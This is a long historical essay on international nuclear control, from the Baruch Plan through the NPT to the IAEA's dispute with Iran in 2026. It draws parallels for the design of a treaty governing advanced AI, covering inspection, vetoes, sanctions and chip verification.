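Less than a year after governments signed the UN Charter, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed removing the Charter's veto on matters of atomic energy. Its plan would have given an international authority control of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide and the power to have violators punished. The Soviet Union refused. The system that later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons took another 25 years to build and was much less ambitious, because it let the great powers keep their own bombs.

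### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

In January 1946 the General Assembly created a 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the preparation of the American position. They relied on a group of consultants. The most influential was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

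The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to check compliance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces, gives their reasons. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps, so a country could legally get most of the way to a bomb before inspectors had a violation to catch. The consultants estimated that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. Able people would not want such dreary work. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science and might not recognise a new way of making bomb material. And any government that suspected its rivals of cheating would be tempted to cheat too.

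The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. It would also run every plant that could produce material for bombs, and do its own weapons research so that nobody could get ahead of it. Countries could still build power stations and use radioactive materials in medicine under licence. Giving the authority sole control of uranium mining would make inspection much easier, because anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

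Part of this rested on the consultants' mistaken belief that the authority could supply countries with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is impossible.

Ian Hogarth's proposal for a single international laboratory for superintelligence uses the same reasoning as the 1946 report. If only one body may do dangerous work, inspectors only need to find such work elsewhere, without judging its purpose. But everyone else has to trust whoever runs that body. A Soviet physicist advising his government in 1946 expected that any such authority would in practice be American.

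### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch knew little about atomic energy and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, so he changed it. He gave private companies a larger role in mining and refining, and he added punishment. His speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, described roughly this sequence:

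1. Governments would agree on a treaty creating the authority, which would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium and taking control of them.
2. The authority would manage all production of bomb material, and would license and inspect less dangerous activities.
3. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating material for one, or seizing one of the authority's plants. No country could veto them.
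4. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and give the authority its remaining knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto because he thought violations would leave too little time for debate. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

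Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, all thought that Baruch was wrong to make the veto his main fight. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it without the Security Council's agreement, and if they were unwilling to fight, winning a vote would not help. The three men were largely right about punishing a great power. A rule against vetoes could have made it easier to organise sanctions against a smaller country with a powerful friend, but in 1946 the only country the Americans were really worried about was the Soviet Union.

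### Who would go first?

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would agree never to make or use atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Committees would discuss how to share scientific knowledge and prevent its misuse. The veto would remain "in any circumstances".

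Many took this to mean that each country would punish only its own violators. Gromyko denied this in July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, and said the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. By autumn the Soviet government had begun to worry about how this looked. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses documents from Stalin's files which show that a scientific adviser warned in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control of atomic energy, with special inspection bodies. These bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

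By the end of 1946, both governments had accepted inspectors on paper, but they still disagreed about the order of the steps. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had openly acknowledged this advantage, assuring American readers that their country would be in "a favorable position" if the scheme broke down during the transition. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would bear the risk instead, because it would have to destroy its only clear military advantage before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union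 was not building a bomb.

In an AI agreement too, a country with a lead will want inspections before it gives anything up, and a country that is behind will want the opposite. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence handles this better than Baruch's plan did, because American and Chinese developers would stop large training runs at the same time and both governments would have the same 120 days to account for their chips. But they would still give up different things, since the United States would lose its lead and China would lose the chance to catch up.

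### The vote in December 1946

On 30 December, 10 members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that the report put the control system outside the Security Council, in effect amended the UN Charter by removing the veto, and did not begin by banning atomic weapons. The recommendations, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, went further than Baruch's speech by also barring governments from using a veto to obstruct inspections.

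The vote had no practical effect because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, predicted this in the next morning's New York Herald Tribune. Talks continued into 1948, but the plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to the official American history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

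### Could any plan have worked?

Historians disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union missed a real chance to agree on atomic control. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, blames the growing hostility of 1946 for the failure of Acheson's original proposal and suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if the proposal had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

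The evidence about Stalin favours Zaidi and Dafoe's view. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, seven months before the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and he opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Gromyko wrote some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Gromyko was recalling this long afterwards and had a reputation to protect, but his account fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

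The American side was not very committed either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up soon. Many officials agreed, and saw little reason to trade away an advantage they expected to keep for years. They were wrong about Soviet uranium, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of them.

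Zaidi and Dafoe also describe a problem that better diplomacy would not have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet atomic plants were, which would have helped American bombers destroy them. The Americans also had secrets to protect, including how few bombs they had. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a rough balance of military power between the two countries. They acknowledge that this is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

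A fairer plan would probably still have failed, but the Soviet Union would have looked more responsible. Baruch's changes matter more as a warning about how rivals see such plans than as a cause of the failure. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead the same way.

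Some Americans wanted to use force instead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell had also argued for threatening war. But the United States did not attack, even while it alone had atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the American public was tired of war, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and officials were too confident of their lead to feel much urgency. This restraint makes it hard to believe that the United States or China would bomb the other's data centres, as the 2025 draft treaty would allow, now that both have nuclear weapons.

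### A smaller agency, and a reason to cooperate

In December 1953, after Britain had tested a bomb and both superpowers had begun work on far more powerful hydrogen bombs, President Eisenhower made a more modest offer to the UN. Under his "Atoms for Peace" proposal, an agency would share nuclear material and knowledge for power, farming and medicine. The Soviet Union at first wanted a pledge against using nuclear weapons before discussing the idea, but later dropped this condition and helped draft the agency's statute. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA.

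The new agency relied on inspection, the method that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had judged inadequate on its own. It owned no mines or enrichment plants and had no authority over any country's weapons. In its early years it inspected only the reactors and materials that a country had agreed to place under safeguards, often because a supplier insisted. Sokolski (2025), in *Early International Nuclear Controls*, criticises Atoms for Peace for neglecting small diversions of material. Its designers worried about a massive Soviet attack, for which a few bombs' worth of plutonium hardly mattered, but a few bombs could transform a smaller country's position. India showed the danger in 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

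The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The following year they set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The crisis also gave Latin American governments a reason to negotiate a treaty, signed in 1967, that kept nuclear weapons out of their region. But the crisis did not lead quickly to a global treaty, and two other fears did at least as much to bring one about.

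China tested a bomb in October 1964, after quarrelling with the Soviet Union, its former patron. France had already built its own force, partly to depend less on the United States. Both superpowers could see that a nuclear ally was harder to control. The Soviet Union also feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. American plans for a shared NATO nuclear fleet, in which West Germans would have served, held up the talks until Washington dropped them in the mid-1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote most of the NPT together. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970.

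Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found that they shared an interest in keeping others from getting nuclear weapons. By then neither had to disarm first, since the treaty set no deadline for either to give up any weapons. On this view, the United States and China will not make a similar deal on AI until they agree on what a stable balance between them would look like.

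Inspection also became much broader. Article III of the NPT required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves. In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a standard safeguards agreement. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets and put their companies at a disadvantage, so the agreement limited routine inspections to selected points in each plant. The United States and Britain also offered to open their civil plants to inspection. An AI agency could similarly limit its inspections to reassure countries that worry about losing trade secrets.

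### An unequal bargain

Under the NPT, a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and any other country can join only without nuclear weapons. The five states that qualify are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. France and China did not join until 1992.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons renounce the bomb and let the IAEA check their compliance in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else get the bomb and, in Article VI, to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on disarmament. Article VI has no deadline, no inspectors and no agreed measure of success. The nuclear powers have dismantled most of the roughly 70,000 weapons that existed in the mid-1980s, but about 12,000 remain.

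India refused to join, arguing that the treaty discriminated against it. Most other countries accepted the inequality. Many had no realistic way of building a bomb, and the treaty offered them some assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. The treaty also lets any member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

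The NPT requires little of the strongest states compared with the Baruch Plan, and it contains no penalties. This helped make it acceptable to Washington and Moscow. An AI treaty on the same pattern would be relatively easy for the United States and China to sign, but it would do little to restrict them, and they train most frontier models.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons. Four countries had tested them by then. Nine have them now, five of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa secretly built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan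 and Ukraine gave up the weapons that the breakup of the Soviet Union had left on their soil.

Kennedy gave his figure in answer to a question about talks to ban nuclear tests, as a warning of what might happen if they failed, though it is often used to show how well the Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked. More than thirty countries have at some point explored building nuclear weapons, which is better evidence that many more could have armed. Researchers disagree about what stopped them.

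The Free Beacon article credits American promises to defend allies with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Francis Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, agrees that these promises mattered but argues that they were only part of a wider effort. He traced seven decades of American policy and found that successive governments worked hard to stop both friends and enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons. His summary in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake*, lists treaties, security guarantees, arms sales, export controls, sanctions and threats of force among the tools they used. South Korea, for example, had an American guarantee, but when it tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States called the alliance itself into question, and Seoul cancelled the purchase in 1976.

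Gavin's history shows what American officials were trying to do more clearly than how much each tool achieved, because officials often used several tools at once. The United States also made large exceptions. It helped Britain's nuclear programme, came to accept Israel's, and eased pressure on Pakistan's in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat, by deterring countries from starting a weapons programme. A government that depends heavily on American trade and protection will avoid a programme if it expects punishment, so the countries that end up under sanctions are mostly those with little to lose. Sanctions appear to have a poor record because Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite them, but that record leaves out the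 countries that never started.

Miller tested this with global data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. From the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made sanctions a credible threat, countries more dependent on the United States were less likely to begin weapons programmes. Sanctions seldom stopped programmes already under way. The study's main weakness is that nobody can observe a programme a government decided not to start. Few countries began programmes in any period, and other things also changed in the 1970s, including NPT membership.

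Miller's results are encouraging for the plan by Trager, Harack and colleagues to have countries write chip restrictions into their own laws in advance, because they suggest that a penalty works best when a government can anticipate it. They are less encouraging about China, which has already built a large AI industry under American chip controls.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman credit both superpowers with making non-proliferation take hold. In their mathematical model of bargaining between the superpowers and other states, the superpowers have to work together to coerce holdouts, which is feasible only if most countries comply willingly in exchange for benefits. Coe and Vaynman then examined the NPT negotiations and assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke its rules. The reactions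 generally fitted the model, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

One clear example of such cooperation came in 1977, when a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Moscow told Washington, and the two governments, with others, pressed South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa did, but it went on to build its bombs. But data on how hard the superpowers pushed cannot establish what other countries would have done without the pressure, and the conclusion about the regime's overall effect depends partly on the model's assumptions.

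*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) examines whether the NPT restrained its members or whether the countries that joined simply did not want the bomb. It uses each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its government's general willingness to make international commitments. After accounting for this willingness, the study found that NPT members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

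A government's readiness to sign treaties on trade or human rights is an imperfect guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. Some treaty members did pursue one, including Iraq, Libya and North Korea. There are so few cases overall that a handful of different decisions could change the estimate. The study also cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of American and Soviet pressure, because both powers pushed countries to join and reacted when members cheated.

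The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The NPT let governments that had little wish for a bomb reassure their neighbours, which left a few difficult cases. The superpowers concentrated their threats on those cases and had the most success with countries that depended on them. Neither the inspectors nor the treaty had to coerce a great power. For AI, the closest parallel would be the United States and China jointly preventing other countries from developing dangerous systems. The nuclear record is a far less certain guide to limits on those two countries themselves.

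Even that parallel depends on the two leading powers wanting the same thing. Washington and Moscow did for most of the NPT's first two decades, although they opposed each other on almost everything else. Their shared interest came from seeing how nuclear-armed allies behaved. A Chinese or American government that regards open-weight models as useful exports has had no comparable experience with AI.

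### The treaty in 2026

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review how well the treaty is working. The latest conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, ended without an agreed document. The last successful one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* listed AI and attacks on nuclear facilities among the new dangers the delegates faced.

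Iran was the immediate cause of the deadlock. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran's nuclear programme. Iran refused and complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, offered four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. L'Orient Today (2026) reported his "deep disappointment".

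The older dispute over disarmament also made agreement harder. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war with Iran and the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The final draft had weaker language on the nuclear powers' duties than earlier versions, according to IPS News (2026), but members still could not agree on it. Even if adopted, it would mainly have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Daryl Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) found that governments still voiced strong support for the treaty but had done little to carry out their promises.

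The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995, stays in force whether or not a review conference agrees on a document. Conferences have repeatedly failed to agree. Their documents need every member's consent, so any one of some 190 governments can block them. Russia did so in 2022 over a reference to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops were occupying. An AI treaty that required consensus at its reviews would give every member a veto over criticism of its own conduct, including members too weak to have won a veto on the Security Council.

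## What happened when nuclear inspectors reported a violation

The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements since 1991. Romania's case was a formality, because its communist regime had committed the breach before it fell and the new government reported it in 1992. The other five were more serious, and they ended very differently.

| Country | How the violation came to light | Referral | What the Security Council did | How it ended |
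|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A defector and post-war inspections exposed secret uranium enrichment | July 1991 | Condemned Iraq and kept the embargo it had imposed over Kuwait | Inspectors dismantled the programme; the United States and Britain invaded in 2003 and found no new one |
| North Korea | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration | April 1993 and February 2003 | Urged it to stay in the NPT in 1993; did nothing in 2003; imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006 | It left the NPT and has dozens of warheads |
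| Libya | American and British intelligence penetrated its smuggling network, and Libya then confessed | March 2004, for information only | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Libya handed over its equipment |
| Syria | Israeli intelligence identified a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 | June 2011 | Discussed the case and took no action | Syria did not rebuild the reactor; a new government let inspectors return in 2025 |
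| Iran | An opposition group and Western intelligence revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002 | February 2006 and September 2026 | Imposed sanctions from 2006, lifted them under the 2015 deal, and has disputed their return since 2025 | Unresolved; inspectors cannot account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium |

Inspectors' own measurements were the first to expose the violation only in North Korea. In the other countries, inspectors mostly confirmed and added detail to what spies, defectors or dissidents had revealed. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on similar help, especially from employees of the companies it inspected.

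### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Syria

During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found nothing missing, while Iraq was building enrichment plants elsewhere. After the Gulf War, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired over the heads of inspectors who were trying to photograph trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Inspectors nevertheless uncovered the programme and dismantled it over the next few years. The IAEA's earlier failure to detect the programme led it to draw up the voluntary protocol that allows more intrusive inspections.

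These inspectors had advantages that few others could expect, because Iraq had just lost a war and was under an embargo that would last until it disarmed. The embargo caused great hardship for civilians. Disarming did not protect Iraq from invasion. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors could not restrain the United States and Britain, two permanent members of the Council that had decided on war and invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

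In 1992, North Korea declared to the IAEA that it had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The UN Security Council responded with a resolution that contained no penalty, and China abstained.

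The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, until the agreement collapsed in a dispute over secret uranium enrichment. The Council did not impose sanctions until North Korea had tested a bomb, 13 years after the first referral. Sanctions could still make the arsenal more expensive, but they came too late to prevent it.

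Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Tripoli. It wanted American sanctions lifted, so Washington could offer relief as well as make threats. Eight years later, rebels aided by NATO aircraft killed Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had admitted to the programme. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

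In Syria, the suspected reactor was bombed before any inspection. The IAEA visited the site once, in 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further access, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Russia and China opposed action in the Security Council. The bombing had already stopped the suspected project, as a penalty would have aimed to do, but it had also destroyed much of the evidence.

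### Iran's first referral and the 2015 deal

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, according to The Journal's *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026). Britain, France and Germany opened negotiations, and Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003. In February 2006 Iran announced it would resume enrichment, and the IAEA's board referred it to the Security Council that month. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for all four sanctions resolutions between 2006 and 2010.

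The sanctions did not stop the programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 2006 and about 19,000 by the end of 2013. The heaviest economic pressure came from outside the UN in 2012, when the United States and the EU cut off Iran's main banks and the EU stopped buying its oil. To reach the 2015 deal, the countries negotiating with Iran also had to accept that it would go on enriching uranium in small amounts. In return, Iran shipped out almost all its enriched uranium, removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and let inspectors into more places.

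The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, calling it the "worst deal ever", and restored American sanctions. Iran began to abandon the limits a year later and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. The most successful agreement to come out of a referral failed after its strongest member left. Neither inspectors nor a better enforcement clause aimed at Iran could have prevented that.

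### Snapback, or how to get round a veto

The 2015 deal included a procedure, known as snapback, in case Russia or China one day tried to shield Iran with a veto. If a participant in the deal complained of "significant non-performance", UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back.

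Britain, France and Germany started the countdown to restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. The Security Council declined to extend the sanctions relief on 19 September, and on 26 September it rejected a last attempt by Russia and China to delay the sanctions. They returned the next day, New York time, according to the United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*.

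China, Iran and Russia called the move "null and void", according to Security Council Report (2025). They argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions, and had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. In their view, all UN sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025.

Snapback avoided the veto, but Russia and China could still obstruct every later step. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) found that the committee had not met in the nine months to June 2026. It had no chair, and Russia and China had blocked all eight experts proposed for its monitoring panel, as well as an American update to the list of sanctions targets. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would also need an automatic way to appoint the people who administer those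 penalties.

### Two wars

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA board found Iran non-compliant with its nuclear obligations, based on old evidence. Inspectors had detected traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared, and Western officials suspect that the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Iran responded by announcing a third enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel had been preparing for months, so the finding was hardly the cause of its attack, but the timing gave Iran a reason to treat inspection as a prelude to bombing.

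Inspectors had planned to visit the new plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. They have still not seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the bombing had missed, but not to the damaged ones.

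The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first strikes. They attacked Natanz on 21 March, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). A ceasefire in April led to a 14-point agreement, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The agreement allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. NDTV's *If US Makes Another Mistake* reports that Trump declared it "over" on 8 July and that Iran suspended it a week later. By mid-November the two sides were in a stalemate, with the US navy blockading Iran and no date set for talks.

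### Since the referral of September 2026

The IAEA's board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, and the Council met the next day. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", in the words of The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

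A week later, Russia and China vetoed the American draft to keep the panel of experts. Britain's ambassador compared this with Russia's veto in March 2024, which ended 14 years of UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea. Massoud reports that she also accused Russia of receiving Iranian drones and North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine. If she is right, an independent panel could have documented Russia's own violations, so Russia had its own reason to block the panel besides protecting an ally. After the North Korean panel closed, the United States and ten other countries set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence without the Council's permission, but it lacks the UN's credibility with governments that distrust Washington.

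On 27 October, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, told the Council that his agency had seen no sign from a distance that Iran was repairing the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*). By early December the Council had adopted no new measure against Iran. In a letter of 2 December, Iran's chargé d'affaires at the UN denied that the Council had any basis even to meet about the 2015 resolution (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

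Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. On 13 November the agency reported that it can no longer verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. With further enrichment, the 60 percent material would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, which is well short of a finding that Iran is making a weapon.

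Accounts of where the material is now differ, and only an inspection could settle which is right. In July, Grossi told RIA Novosti that satellite images had shown no major movement and that the material was probably still where inspectors last saw it. In November, Western officials told Reuters that intelligence reports placed a "significant portion" of it deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

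### Stonewalling or self-protection?

Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. The traces of uranium at undeclared sites support this charge, because Iran had failed to explain them for years before it was bombed. The American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking also for Britain, France and Germany, said in September that the referral was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". Grossi told the Council that a country cannot suspend its legal obligations on its own authority.

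Iran replies that the attacks have made safe access "materially impossible" and that inspectors' information could help its enemies. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. On 15 November, the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), he suggested the request to inspect them was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran also fears that an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised his staff would try to protect confidential information.

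Iran's fear has a precedent. In 1999, American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used the work of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An attacker who read even an honest inspector's report would learn which bunkers had survived and where the uranium was. But secrecy would also help a government that wanted to build a bomb unobserved, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to the bombed sites. The procedures were supposed to address Iran's security concerns, and Grossi still thinks they would work.

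An AI agency would face the same difficulty under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, which would let members attack violators and would require all inspection data to be sent to the United States and China. A third country that feared an attack would have good reason to hide its chips, even if it had broken no rules.

### How often sanctions and treaties work

Five nuclear cases are too few to give a success rate, so a larger sample of UN sanctions is useful. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and practitioners, studied 63 episodes between 1991 and 2013 in which the UN imposed sanctions on particular people, organisations or goods (Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, *Targeted Sanctions*, 2016). For each episode, researchers judged how far the UN had achieved its aim and how much the sanctions had contributed. Sanctions meant to change a target's behaviour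 succeeded only about 10 percent of the time. Those meant to restrict what a target could do, or to signal that it had broken an international norm, succeeded a little over a quarter of the time.

These percentages rest on expert judgement, because UN sanctions nearly always coincide with negotiations, other countries' sanctions or threats of force, and nobody can measure the UN's share of the effect exactly. Most of the episodes involved civil wars and terrorism, and only those of Iran and North Korea involved nuclear programmes. For AI, the figure for restricting a target may be more relevant than the figure for changing its behaviour, because exporters who withheld chips could slow a forbidden project even if the government behind it never agreed to stop.

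Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) looked at treaties more broadly in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They gathered 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended, but those on the environment, human rights, war, the seas and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed signs of making these treaties more effective.

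This is the best statistical support for putting penalties into an AI treaty, but it is not strong. Researchers have studied only a small fraction of the world's treaties, and few of the studies were about security. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties that they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty they dislike would achieve much less. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that the NPT restrained its members even though it contains no penalties of its own, which suggests that a treaty can work without them.

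### Detection, punishment and the cases nobody sees

Exposure sometimes changed what a government did before the Security Council imposed any penalty. In 2007, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in autumn 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the discovery of its secret work. But American troops had invaded neighbouring Iraq that spring, so fear of attack may have mattered as much as embarrassment. North Korea's exposure likewise led to the eight-year freeze, though the United States had considered bombing its reactor.

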